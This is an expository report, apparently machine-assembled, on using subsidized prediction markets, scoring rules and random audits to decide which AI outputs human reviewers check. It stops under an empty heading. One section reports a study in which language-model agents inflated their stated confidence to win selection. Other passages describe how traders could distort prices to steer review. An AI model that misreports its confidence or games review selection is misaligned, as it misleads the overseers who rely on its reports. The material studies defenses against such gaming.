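# Using Subsidized Prediction Markets to Decide Which AI Outputs Humans Review

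## What does it mean to ration human review of AI work?

A subsidized prediction market for AI review is a proposed way to choose which AI-generated work people should check. AI systems now produce code, answers and reports faster than people can read them, so an organization that relies on human checking has to leave some work unchecked. Under the proposal, people or other AI models bet on what a careful reviewer would find in each piece. The organization, called the sponsor, puts up money to make the betting worthwhile, and its reviewers start with the pieces that market prices suggest are worst.

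In this report, an output is one piece of AI work, such as a code change or an answer to a customer. A verdict is a trusted human reviewer's finding on one output, in the simplest case "defective" or "sound". The review budget is the number of outputs reviewers can check, or the money they can spend, in a given period. Triage means choosing which outputs humans review.

### The shortage

The best evidence comes from software. Programmers submit their work as pull requests, which are sets of proposed edits that a colleague normally reads before they are merged into the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI tools to double the number of merged pull requests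 per engineer, and the engineers reached it in the tenth month. By then the company's total volume of pull requests was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled.

The share of pull requests that got at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The remaining human reviews also became less likely to include comments, and the share of pull requests with at least one comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%.

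He and colleagues checked whether more broken code was getting through by looking at reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. They treat this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because reverts miss defects that nobody noticed and a growing volume of changes dilutes the share. Most of the skipped reviews might have found nothing, which would mean the harm from skipping them comes from a small number of bad changes, or reverts might be too crude a measure. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and He and colleagues list how to allocate human attention across AI output as an open question.

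That was one company with an unlimited budget for AI tools, but the complaint is common elsewhere. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company. Among those whose careers predate AI-written code, 56% said keeping up with review had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. Developers who used AI to help them review reported no less difficulty than those who didn't. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a smaller survey in which 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. However, a company that sells AI code review sponsored that survey.

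Review is harder to keep up with in volunteer projects, because strangers can submit work at will. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Andrew Lamb (2026), who reviews code for the open-source project Apache DataFusion, reports that its backlog grew from about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 to 500 by mid-October. One account opened twelve in under three hours. Most AI-generated pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub get no review, according to Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*. Science has a similar problem. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites the preprint server arXiv's decision to limit each submitter to two papers a month, and an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

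Reviewers already do triage informally. Many used to read a trusted colleague's code lightly and a newcomer's closely, but that habit fails when nobody knows how much of the work the colleague did. One developer told Newman and colleagues that now "every PR needs to have the exact same scrutiny", as if an intern had written it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 239 practitioners said they look for a limited scope, a stated reason for the change, evidence of testing, and a person who will answer questions and own the code afterwards. These cues are sensible, but they do not give an estimate of how likely a given output is to be defective, which a market price or a model's score would supply.

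### The allocation problem

Suppose *N* outputs arrive and reviewers can check *k* of them. Output *i* has probability *pᵢ* of being defective, and missing the defect would cause a loss of *cᵢ*. Without review, the expected loss from output *i* is *pᵢ* × *cᵢ*. If a review always catches a defect and someone then fixes it, reviewing the output removes all of that expected loss. A review plan therefore saves the sum of *pᵢ* × *cᵢ* over the outputs it includes, and when every review takes the same effort, the best plan includes the *k* outputs with the largest products.

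Swapping outputs shows why the best plan is to review the *k* with the highest expected loss. If a plan includes an output with an expected loss of $40 and leaves out one with an expected loss of $90, exchanging them saves $50 more and uses no extra review. Repeating this until no such pair remains leaves the top *k*. An output with a 5% chance of a $20,000 mistake (expected loss $1,000) belongs ahead of one with a 30% chance of a $1,000 mistake (expected loss $300), because the higher cost outweighs the lower probability. When all mistakes cost the same, the best plan is to review the outputs most likely to be defective.

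This rule closely resembles the probability ranking principle used in search engine design. The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Retrieval* states that a system serves its user best by listing documents in decreasing order of their probability of relevance, assuming that the relevance of one document does not depend on the others. *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR* (Robertson, 1977) showed that the principle can fail without such assumptions. The independence assumption is doubtful for AI outputs, because outputs from the same model tend to share mistakes. If forty reports contain the same wrong unit conversion, the first review exposes the other thirty-nine, and a reviewer who keeps to the original order wastes time on errors she already knows about. Updating the ranking as verdicts come in avoids this.

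The other assumptions can be relaxed too. When some reviews take longer than others, *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides each output's value by the time its review takes and ranks outputs by the result. This is a good shortcut, but the exact answer requires solving a knapsack problem, which means finding the most valuable mix of items of different sizes that fits in a bag of fixed capacity.

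Park and colleagues also drop the assumption that catching a defect means fixing it. They built a test set of 720 answers to financial and scientific questions, half of them deliberately wrong, and allowed 144 reviews. One queue ranked answers by suspicion alone. The other multiplied suspicion by severity and by how easily the answer could be corrected from the available evidence. Both left about 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed, which is close to the minimum possible with 144 reviews and 360 errors. But the first queue selected about 43 wrong answers that could be corrected from the evidence, and the second selected about 102. Since Park and colleagues planted the errors and set the rules for what counted as repairable, the size of the gap is weak evidence about real workplaces. The reasoning behind the second queue still applies there, because a review is useful only to the extent that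 it prevents harm.

Triage also differs from measurement, although both use up reviewers' time. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studies a firm that wants accurate averages across many tasks. For that purpose, human labels are most useful where the AI's predictions leave the most variation unexplained. Checking an output that is almost certainly broken barely improves an estimate, even though triage would put that output at the top of the queue.

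### Recall at budget

A hypothetical organization has 10,000 AI outputs, 500 (5%) of which are defective. All defects cost the same. At $50 per review, reviewing everything would cost $500,000, but the organization's budget is $25,000, enough for 500 reviews.

The natural yardstick for a ranking is recall at budget, the share of all defective outputs that fall among those reviewed:

recall at budget = defective outputs reviewed ÷ all defective outputs

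If the organization picks its 500 outputs at random, about 5% will be defective, so it will find about 25 defects, give or take about nine. With a perfect ranking, all 500 defective outputs would be at the top and it would find every one, while real methods find a number in between.

| Choice of the 500 outputs | Defects found | Recall at budget | Review cost per defect found |
|---|---|---|---|
| By lot | about 25 | 5% | $1,000 |
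| A ranking with 150 defects in its top 500 | 150 | 30% | $167 |
| A perfect ranking | 500 | 100% | $50 |

Researchers who predict software bugs have long used this measure under the name Recall@20%, the share of defective modules that inspectors find with 20% of the effort of inspecting everything. *Improving classifier-based effort-aware software defect prediction by reducing ranking errors* (2024) calls it the most practical measure of its kind. The review budget limits the highest possible score, so with 250 reviews instead of 500, even a perfect ranking would reach only 50%. The measure is also awkward to compute, because the denominator includes defects in outputs that nobody reviewed. A sponsor has to estimate the number of those defects, for instance by auditing a random sample of outputs.

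### Good rankings with bad probabilities

Forecasters call a set of probabilities calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that about one in ten of the outputs marked 10% turns out to be defective. Recall at budget does not require calibration. Suppose a scoring program assigns 0.51 to each of the 500 defective outputs and 0.49 to each of the 9,500 sound ones, a case adapted from *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023). These probabilities are badly calibrated, since they imply that nearly half of all outputs are defective, but they rank every defective output above every sound one. Conversely, a program that assigns 5% to every output is perfectly calibrated but no better than random selection at choosing which outputs to review.

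Only the order of the scores matters, so any transformation that preserves it leaves recall at budget unchanged. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) states the practical consequence: "Discrimination is the hard part. Calibration is the fixable part." Discrimination here means telling defective outputs from sound ones. A sponsor with a few hundred verdicts can learn that a score of 0.51 means "almost certainly defective" and relabel it, but this relabeling will not separate outputs that the scores failed to separate.

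Calibration matters again when some mistakes cost more than others. Suppose output A has a 10% chance of a $1,000 mistake and output B has a 2% chance of a $4,000 mistake. Their expected losses are $100 and $80, so A should be reviewed first. If the scores are inflated to 50% for A and 40% for B, A still has the higher probability, but the calculated losses become $500 and $1,600, which puts B first. A sponsor also needs calibrated probabilities to decide whether to buy one more $50 review, because that depends on whether the expected loss exceeds $50.

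### Contracts, scoring rules and subsidies

A prediction market gets its probabilities from trade in contracts. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) calls the simplest kind "winner-take-all". It pays $1 if a specified event happens and nothing otherwise. Here the event would be that a reviewer finds a particular output defective. If the contract sells for 12 cents, a trader who puts the chance at 20% expects to make 8 cents on each one, so she buys. Her buying pushes the price up, and traders who think the chance is lower push it back down by selling. People usually read the resulting price as a consensus estimate of the probability, though it can differ from the average trader's belief. Prediction markets have done fairly well on elections. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) cites a comparison in which the Iowa Electronic Market, a small election market,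 was more accurate than major opinion polls 451 times out of 596. But elections attract many traders, and every election contract is eventually settled. With 500 reviews for 10,000 outputs, 9,500 contracts would never be settled.

A proper scoring rule obtains a probability from one person, with no market. It is a payment formula under which a forecaster expects to earn most by reporting her true probability. Let *r* be her report that an output is defective and *p* what she really believes. The Brier rule, in its simplest form, pays 1 − (1 − *r*)² dollars if the output is defective and 1 − *r*² if it is sound. The logarithmic rule pays *a* + *b* ln *r* if it is defective and *a* + *b* ln(1 − *r*) if it is sound, where *a* and *b* are constants and *b* is positive. To check that honesty pays, take her expected payment and see how it changes as she raises *r*:

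- Brier: *p*[1 − (1 − *r*)²] + (1 − *p*)[1 − *r*²] has slope 2(*p* − *r*).
- Logarithmic: *a* + *b*[*p* ln *r* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*)] has slope *b*(*p* − *r*) ÷ [*r*(1 − *r*)].

Both slopes are positive while *r* is below *p* and negative once it is above, so the expected payment peaks at *r* = *p*. The exact formula matters. If a rule paid *r* dollars for a defective output and 1 − *r* dollars for a sound one, a forecaster who believed an output had a 10% chance of being defective would report zero, because she would expect 90 cents instead of the 82 cents she would expect from reporting 10%. When only 5% of outputs are defective, nearly every report would be zero, and the reports could not be used to rank the outputs. Under the Brier rule, the same forecaster expects 91 cents for reporting 10% and 90 cents for reporting zero, so honesty earns her only one cent more. The logarithmic rule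 penalizes a false report of zero much more heavily, because ln 0 is minus infinity.

The market needs a subsidy because traders otherwise have little reason to bet against each other. Without outside money, one trader's gain is another's loss, so a rational trader should wonder what the person offering the bet knows. Hanson describes the extreme case, in which one person knows something about an event, everyone else knows that they themselves know nothing, and no one trades. Ten thousand contracts on separate AI outputs would come close to that. A sponsor can get trading started by offering to trade at a quoted price and accepting that it will, on average, lose money to informed traders. In return, the sponsor learns from how their trades move the price. Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), an automated market maker whose loss has a fixed upper limit, is one way to provide this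 subsidy.

The market's subsidy would most likely come out of the review budget. If the sponsor with $25,000 lost $1 per output to traders on 10,000 outputs, it would spend $10,000 on the ranking and have enough left for 300 reviews instead of 500. The market would be worth funding only if those 300 reviews caught more defects than 500 reviews guided by a cheaper ranking.

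## How can bets pay off when most outputs are never reviewed?

A bet on an output can be worth placing even if a reviewer will probably never look at it, as long as the trader can't rule out that one will. The basic protocol has five steps:

1. The sponsor opens a contract on each output's verdict at a seed price, such as 5 cents for a 5% chance of a defect.
2. Traders buy and sell until a deadline.
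3. The sponsor uses the closing prices to choose outputs for review.
4. Reviewers give their verdicts, and the sponsor settles the contracts on those outputs.
5. The sponsor cancels all trades on the other outputs and returns the money.

If the sponsor chose 500 of the 10,000 outputs to review at random, each contract would have a 5% chance of settling, and a trader who expects to make $2 on a bet if it settles would expect to make 10 cents by placing it. Raising all stakes twentyfold would restore her expected profit to $2. Rare review therefore weakens the incentive to trade but doesn't bias prices. The bias arises in step 3, when the sponsor uses prices to help decide which bets settle.

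### Proposals since 2015

The idea of betting on a judge who sees only a sample comes from online moderation. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, sketched an early version in *Applications of Security Deposits and Prediction Markets* (2015). In his imagined forum, upvotes and downvotes are bets on whether a panel would call a comment good, and the comment's author must place the first bet in its favor. Comments with high prices appear more prominently, and nothing else happens to 99% of them. The other 1% of comments go to the panel, whose vote settles the bets. Buterin also considered making a comment's chance of being judged proportional to the amount bet on it, or having a small part of the panel judge each comment so that every market settles.

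Three years later he applied the idea to spam and scams. In Buterin's *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs* (2018; a DAO is an organization that its members run through blockchain software), a judge called Doug may have time to review fewer than 0.01% of posts. Users bet at even odds on what Doug would decide. If they stake 40 units of cryptocurrency for a post and 30 against it, each supporter risks only 0.75 of every unit, so that the two sides' stakes match. Doug reviews posts picked at random, with either equal chances or chances proportional to the money bet on them, and bettors on all other posts get their money back. A post's author no longer has to bet, but Buterin suggests a bet of about $0.50 for forums that need more betting.

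A reader asked why anyone would bet against obvious spam if nobody takes the other side. Buterin answered that spammers would bet on their own posts to keep them visible for longer, and everyone else would profit from their losses. He conceded that some manipulation would then always have to succeed, because without it nobody would have a reason to downvote. He also ruled out subsidizing each market with outside money, because a spammer could post junk, bet against it and collect the subsidy. A sponsor that subsidizes bets on AI outputs faces the same risk if the people or models producing them can also trade.

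Both of Buterin's designs use prices directly to decide which posts readers see. The judge is there mainly to keep bettors honest, so it is enough for the judge to rule on a random sample of posts. AI triage also needs reviews to catch defects, so a sponsor will want to concentrate reviews on the outputs with the highest prices.

Another approach replaces the bettors with a model. *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality* (Christiano, 2016) proposes that a trusted moderator judge a limited number of comments, and that a machine-learning model trained on those judgments predict what she would say about the rest. Ratings from ordinary users improve the predictions. This needs no stakes or subsidy, but nobody has a financial reason to point out the model's mistakes.

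The two approaches can be combined by using the model's estimate as the starting price and letting people bet against it where they think it is wrong. The sponsor's subsidy then mostly pays for corrections to the estimate, instead of paying traders to rediscover information already in it. The model's operator needs no special role, because it can fund a program that trades under the same rules as everyone else.

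Some designs also change which outputs the judge sees. A sponsor could review an output only when traders keep betting against each other on it, and pay for the review with the money the losing side forfeits. This saves reviews on outputs that traders agree about, including those they all expect to be defective. A forum can hide such posts, and a company could have an AI system redo such outputs, without a review. But if a person has to find and repair the defect, this rule works badly, because the reviewer would skip an output that traders agree is 90% likely to be defective and check one where they dispute a 30% estimate.

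When the sponsor needs only the single best item, one judgment can settle every bet. Traders bet on which item will win. At a random moment, the sponsor draws two items, each with a probability equal to its price, and a judge picks the better one. If the same item is drawn twice, it wins. Contracts on the winner pay $1 and all others pay nothing, so no bets are refunded. Suppose an item has a price of 10% and would beat a typical rival 60% of the time. It has a 1% chance of being drawn twice and an 18% chance of being drawn once, so it wins 1% + 18% × 60% = 11.8% of the time. A trader who recognizes its quality can pay 10 cents for a contract worth 11.8 cents on average. This method works for a contest with one winner, but reviewers working through a queue have to find hundreds of defects.

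In February 2025 Buterin described a design without trading, which he called "distilled human judgement". Participants, who can be AI models, answer every question on a list. A jury answers a sample of the questions, and each participant is scored on how well their answers agree with the jury's. Requiring an answer to every question prevents participants from choosing only the easy ones.

### How reviewing the highest prices distorts them

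Suppose the sponsor refunds bets on unreviewed outputs and is more likely to review an output when its price is higher. Let *p*₀ be the current price, π the probability a trader assigns to a defect, *p* the price to which she moves the market, and *q*(*p*) the chance of a review at that price. Under the LMSR, she receives *b* ln(*p* ÷ *p*₀) if the reviewer finds a defect and *b* ln[(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*₀)] if not, where the liquidity parameter *b* scales both amounts. If she has raised the price, the second amount is negative, so she loses money when the reviewer finds no defect.

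Her expected profit from a settled bet has a convenient form in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability is from another:

KL(π‖*p*) = π ln(π ÷ *p*) + (1 − π) ln[(1 − π) ÷ (1 − *p*)]

It is zero when *p* = π and grows as they move apart. A settled bet earns her *b*[KL(π‖*p*₀) − KL(π‖*p*)] on average, which is largest when she moves the price exactly to her belief. But she only gets this if a review takes place, so her expected profit is

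*q*(*p*) × *b*[KL(π‖*p*₀) − KL(π‖*p*)].

She gains by pushing the price slightly above π. The second factor is flat at its peak, *p* = π, so she loses almost no accuracy, while the chance of a review keeps rising.

For example, suppose the price starts at 5%, her belief is 10%, *b* is $100, and the chance of a review equals the price after her bet. If she honestly reports 10%, her bet settles 10% of the time and earns $2.07 on average when it does, for an expected profit of 20.7 cents. She does best by reporting about 11.7%. Her average profit on a settled bet then falls 7%, to $1.92, but her bet settles 11.7% of the time, or 17% more often, so her expected profit rises to 22.5 cents.

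The distortion can change recall at budget because it depends on where the market opens, rather than inflating every price in the same way. If the price had started at 20%, the same trader would want to lower it toward 10% but would stop at about 12.9%, because lowering it further would make a review too unlikely. Two outputs that she considers equally risky would end up at 11.7% and 12.9% only because they opened at different prices.

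A strict cutoff does more damage. Suppose the sponsor reviews every output priced at 15% or more and refunds bets on the rest. The trader who believes the probability is 10% earns nothing by moving the price from 5% to 10%, because the sponsor will cancel her bet. If she pushes the price to 15%, she expects to make about 98 cents. She would do this for any cutoff up to about 17%, and the output she bet on could then take a reviewer away from a riskier one.

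The cutoff also discourages a trader from lowering the price of a sound output enough to remove it from the review queue. Suppose an output is priced at 30% and she has good reason to think its risk is 2%. Moving the price to 2% would remove the output from the queue and void her bet. Stopping just above the 15% cutoff earns her an expected $17.64, but the output stays in the queue. A sponsor that refunds all bets on outputs below the cutoff therefore pays nothing for the information that would save it a wasted review. In practice, traders wouldn't know exactly where the cutoff will fall, which weakens both effects, but they could often guess it from the other prices.

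### Random audits and scaled payouts

The remedy is to divide each settled payout by the chance that the output had of being reviewed. The factor *q*(*p*) then cancels:

*q*(*p*) × [1 ÷ *q*(*p*)] × *b*[KL(π‖*p*₀) − KL(π‖*p*)] = *b*[KL(π‖*p*₀) − KL(π‖*p*)]

Her best report is again π. The division is possible only if *q*(*p*) is above zero for every output, so even the outputs that look safest need some chance of review, which random audits provide.

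Suppose the sponsor uses 400 of its 500 reviews on the outputs with the highest prices and picks 100 of the other 9,600 outputs at random for the rest. Outputs in the first group are certain to be reviewed, so their contracts pay the normal amounts. Each output in the second group has a 100 ÷ 9,600, or 1 in 96, chance of review, so the sponsor multiplies gains and losses by 96 for those that are reviewed. The trader who knows that the output priced at 30% is almost certainly sound now does best by moving its price all the way to 2%. With *b* at $100, she expects to make $27.56 by doing so, compared with $17.64 if she stops at 15%.

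She reaches that average through rare and very large payments, so a sponsor would use a much smaller *b*. Even with *b* at $1, she would win about $32 if an audit found the output sound and lose about $260 if it found a defect. The sponsor has to make sure she can pay, and the simplest way is to hold her full possible loss as a deposit. The cancellation is exact only for traders who care only about their average profit. A trader who dislikes risk would prefer her output to be among the top 400, where she gets a modest payment for certain, so she would still have some reason to push prices up.

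Audits use reviews that could have gone to riskier outputs. In the earlier example, the top 500 outputs in a ranking contained 150 of the 500 defects. If 130 of those are in the top 400, the last 100 price-based reviews would find 20 more. The other 9,600 outputs contain 370 defects, so 100 random audits would find about four. The sponsor would therefore find about 16 fewer defects by using those 100 reviews as audits to keep traders honest. Running fewer audits would reduce this loss but raise the multiplier, which would be 39 with 250 audits and 476 with 20.

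The sponsor also uses the audits to estimate the number of missed defects, which is needed to calculate recall at budget. Finding four defects in 100 audits gives an estimate of about 384 among the 9,600 outputs. This is rough, with a standard error of nearly 200, but the sponsor would have no estimate without audits. Pooling audits over several periods would make the estimate more precise.

A simpler variant separates payment from triage. The sponsor randomly picks 100 of the 10,000 outputs to audit, settles bets only on those, and multiplies the payouts by 100. It uses market prices to choose the other 400 outputs for review, but those reviews don't affect anyone's earnings, so no trader can change her chance of being paid by moving a price. The drawback is that the sponsor pays for 500 verdicts and uses only 100 of them to settle bets. In either version, the sponsor should make the random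 draw after trading closes, because a trader who learned early which outputs reviewers would audit could concentrate on those and ignore the rest.

### Decision markets

The theory behind this correction comes from decision markets, which Hanson proposed as a way to choose between actions. For each action, an organization runs a market on what would happen if it took that action. It then takes the action with the best forecast and cancels the bets on the others. Chen, Kash and colleagues give the example of a manager choosing between two developers in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. Market prices imply that developer A has a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and B has an 80% chance. A trader agrees about B but believes that A's chance is 70%. If she corrects only A's price, the manager hires B, her bet on A is cancelled, and she earns nothing. If she also pushes B's price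 below 70%, the manager hires A, she gets paid for her correction, and her false bets on B are cancelled.

Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that no scoring rule can remove this temptation in a market whose sponsor always takes the action with the best forecast. If there is only one forecaster, the right payments can lead her to reveal which action is best. However, *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), a paper on AI systems as forecasters, points out that symmetric scoring rules, which treat all outcomes alike, cannot achieve even this.

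Chen and colleagues extended the result by proving that honest reporting can be every trader's best choice only if each action has some chance of being taken, whatever the market prices are. When this condition holds, dividing an ordinary proper score by the chance of the chosen action is enough to make honesty the best choice. This division increases the organization's largest possible loss, which grows without limit as the smallest chance approaches zero. Chen and colleagues suggest working backward from the budget by giving each action the smallest chance that keeps the largest possible payment affordable, and adding the remaining probability to the preferred action.

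Their guarantee covers one report at a time. A trader who trades more than once may still gain by misleading others first and correcting the price later, as in an ordinary prediction market.

Reviewing a code change doesn't affect whether it is defective, and a careful reviewer should reach the same verdict whether the change was chosen by market price or by lottery. In hiring, by contrast, choosing A over B affects whether the project finishes on time, and nobody learns how B would have done.

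This does not remove the temptation to mislead. According to *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, traders with no stake in the decision still gain by misleading if some markets become void and prices influence which ones. A refund market with price-based review meets both conditions.

Random selection is much cheaper for reviews than for hiring. Chen and colleagues admit that a manager's promise to hire the slower developer with some small probability is hardly credible, since managers prefer faster developers. Auditing a low-priced output costs only one review, or $50 in the running example, and the sponsor also learns something about the defects it is missing. Many organizations already audit random samples of their work for that reason. The sponsor can also run 100 lotteries in one period, whereas the manager fills one job.

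### Audited Pivot Scoring

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents behave when their stated confidence determines which ones are selected. In the main experiment, six language-model agents each offered material for a web search query and stated how likely it was to be relevant. A coordinator selected the two most confident agents. The team ran 200 queries with agents built on two small Qwen models and the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

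Each agent first reported its confidence, and the same model then reported again under different reward rules. When agents were rewarded only for being selected, their reported confidence was 0.218 higher than when the question was repeated neutrally. Of the agents whose honest reports would have left them outside the top two, 95.8% now reported enough confidence to get in. Adding a Brier score reduced the increase to 0.070, but 51.6% of these agents still crossed the cutoff.

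A proper score fails here because crossing the cutoff brings the full benefit of selection, while a small exaggeration brings only a tiny penalty. Under the Brier rule, the expected penalty for exaggerating by *d* is *d*², so an agent gains whenever the benefit of selection exceeds *d*². In these experiments, selection was worth one point and the largest expected penalty was also one point, so an agent that could get selected by exaggerating almost always gained by doing so. The results show that language models respond to such incentives, but they provide little evidence of how often models would exaggerate for smaller rewards.

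The proposed remedy, Audited Pivot Scoring, changes the payment in four ways:

- It subtracts the benefit of being selected.
- It audits every candidate with a probability fixed in advance, whether or not the coordinator selected it, and divides the audited payments by that probability.
- It credits a selected agent if an audit finds its material relevant, and charges it for the value of whatever it displaced.
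- It adds a Brier score.

Suppose there is one place and the strongest rival reports 0.6. An agent that believes its material has a 0.5 chance of being relevant could bluff by reporting 0.7. It would win the place and expect a credit of 0.5, but it would be charged 0.6 for displacing the rival, so it would lose 0.1 on average. The Brier score would lower its expected payment by another 0.04. An agent that honestly reports a belief of 0.7 would expect to gain 0.1 from the same place. Zhou and colleagues prove that honest reporting is the unique best choice for an agent that cares only about its average payment in the current round, provided the coordinator knows exactly what selection is worth.

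They compared this with a simpler method, Compensated Proper Scoring, based on the work of the computer scientist Craig Boutilier. He showed how to pay experts who have a stake in a decision so that the payment cancels out that stake. Compensated Proper Scoring subtracts the benefit of selection and adds a Brier score, but does not charge for displacement. In this part of the experiment, the agents could consult a table of the expected payment for each possible report before choosing which report to make.

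| Payment rule | Average gap between report and belief | Excluded agents that reported their way in | Queries with the same selection as under honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score only | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Compensated Proper Scoring | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited Pivot Scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Most of the improvement came from subtracting the benefit, and Audited Pivot Scoring, the more elaborate method, reproduced the honest selection less often than the simpler one. It did better when agents made errors in working out their best report. In simulations with moderate errors of this kind, it chose the wrong agents or put them in the wrong order in 11.2% of cases, compared with 18.6% for the simpler method. An agent that bluffs loses more under Audited Pivot Scoring, so a small miscalculation is less likely to tempt it to bluff.

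The paper also reports runs in which a program, not a language model, picked the most profitable report. In those runs, Audited Pivot Scoring led to the honest selection on 99.2% of the search queries. This confirms that the formulas work as proved, but it isn't evidence about how agents behave. With only a Brier score, the program distorted the DeepSeek agents' reports most, although their underlying beliefs were the most accurate. Zhou and colleagues caution that this doesn't make DeepSeek more strategic, because the size of a profitable exaggeration depends on how far the honest report is from the cutoff. But the result does mean that a sponsor can't solve the problem by recruiting better-informed forecasters.

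Sparse auditing made payments much more variable. When the coordinator audited each candidate with a probability of 10%, payments varied 15 times as much as with full auditing in the search task and 30 times as much in a second task, diagnosing database failures. More than half of the rounds had no audit. A review market with thousands of outputs would always have some audits, but if each output had a 1 in 96 chance of review, a trader's earnings would vary much more than they did in these tasks.

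The method is also sensitive to errors in the assumed benefit of selection. When the true benefit was 5% higher or lower than the coordinator believed, Audited Pivot Scoring still produced the honest selection in 46.5% of cases, compared with about 15% for the simpler method. This sensitivity is a problem for a refund market, where the benefit of a review is the trader's own expected profit. The sponsor can't calculate that profit and subtract it, because it depends on the private belief the sponsor is trying to find out. Dividing payouts by the chance of a review removes the benefit without anyone having to know its size. The sponsor would still need to subtract benefits from outside the market, such as an author's wish to avoid scrutiny, and the proof doesn't cover collusion or benefits that the sponsor can't observe.

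### Settling bets without a verdict

Even with audits, more than 9,000 of the 10,000 contracts never settle. In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) propose three mechanisms that score forecasts against a proxy instead of the missing verdict. These mechanisms keep forecasters honest, so the sponsor can always take the action that looks best instead of sometimes choosing at random.

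*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that can pay forecasters without anyone observing the outcome. Forecasters report one at a time, and after each report there is some chance that the market closes. The sponsor then pays all but the last few according to how well their reports predicted the final one. The reasoning is that the final report is a reasonable stand-in for the truth, because the last forecaster has seen everyone else's reports and so knows the most.

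For AI outputs this would save reviews, but the stand-in for a human verdict could be poor. A contract on one of 10,000 outputs might attract only two or three forecasters, and the last may know little more than the first. If they all use similar AI models, they may also share the blind spots that human review is supposed to catch. And if everyone expects the seed price to stay unchanged until the end, the safest choice is to report that price. Detecting these problems would still require some human verdicts, so the scheme could reduce the number of random audits but not safely replace them.

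*Evidence Markets* (2026) instead has traders submit evidence with their bets. When no outside verdict is available, the market settles on the accumulated evidence. A language model checks each submission, and the submitter puts up a stake. Under the proof's assumptions, a trader can gain at most a small amount by misreporting a belief or withholding evidence. The paper's running example is a market on which AI model is best for a given task, but the approach would also suit code review. A test that makes a program fail is strong evidence of a defect, and a reviewer or another program can check it in seconds. There is no equally quick way to prove that a change is sound, so the absence of a failing test could mean either that the code works or that nobody searched thoroughly for a defect.

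## What does the subsidy cost, and what does it buy?

The sponsor pays most of what informed traders earn, whether a human verdict or a stand-in settles the bets. Under the LMSR, the sponsor can calculate the most it could pay before trading opens. It usually pays much less, depending on how much traders know that the seed price doesn't already reflect.

### From a scoring rule to a market maker

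Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster receives *a* + *b* ln *r*, where *r* is the probability she gave to whatever happened. Hanson turned the rule into a market by letting people use it one after another. A trader can replace the current probability with her own at any time. She receives the score for her report and pays the score for the report she replaced. If she moves the probability of a defect from *p*₀ to *p* and the reviewer finds one, she gains *b* ln *p* − *b* ln *p*₀, which equals the *b* ln(*p* ÷ *p*₀) used earlier. Each trader covers the score of the trader before her, so the sponsor only has to pay the last one.

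Most people would rather buy and sell contracts than report probabilities. Chen and Pennock, in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, show how to convert one into the other. Suppose there are *n* possible verdicts, and contract *i* pays $1 if verdict *i* occurs. Let *qᵢ* be the number of these contracts that traders hold (it has nothing to do with the review chance *q*(*p*) used earlier), and let *C* be a running total of what traders have paid. If verdict *i* occurs, traders as a group gain *qᵢ* − *C*. For the contracts to pay the same as the scoring rule, this gain has to equal *b* ln *pᵢ* for every verdict, ignoring the constant *a*:

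*qᵢ* − *C* = *b* ln *pᵢ*, so *pᵢ* = exp[(*qᵢ* − *C*) ÷ *b*]

Prices must add up to 1, and only one formula for *C* makes them do so:

*C*(*q*) = *b* ln Σ exp(*qᵢ* ÷ *b*)

Putting this back into the expression for *pᵢ* gives the price of each contract:

*pᵢ* = exp(*qᵢ* ÷ *b*) ÷ Σ exp(*qⱼ* ÷ *b*)

A trader whose purchase changes the quantities from *q* to *q*′ pays *C*(*q*′) − *C*(*q*).

Suppose *b* is $1 and a contract on a defect opens at 5 cents. The sponsor sets this price by starting the quantity for "sound" at zero and the quantity for "defective" at ln(0.05 ÷ 0.95), or −2.944. A trader who believes the chance of a defect is 20% buys until the price reaches 20 cents, when the second quantity is ln(0.20 ÷ 0.80), or −1.386. She has bought 1.558 contracts for 17.2 cents, which the cost formula gives as ln 1.25 − ln 1.0526. If the output is defective, she receives $1.558 and makes a profit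 of $1.39, which is ln(0.20 ÷ 0.05), as the scoring rule requires. If it is sound, she loses her 17.2 cents. She expects to make 14 cents, by her own estimate of the chance.

Now suppose a second trader finds a defect and pushes the price from 20 to 99 cents. She buys 5.98 contracts for $4.38 and makes $1.60 when the reviewer confirms the defect. The sponsor has lost $2.99 to the two traders combined. It would have lost the same amount if one trader had moved the price all the way, or if ten traders had each moved it part of the way.

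### How much the sponsor can lose

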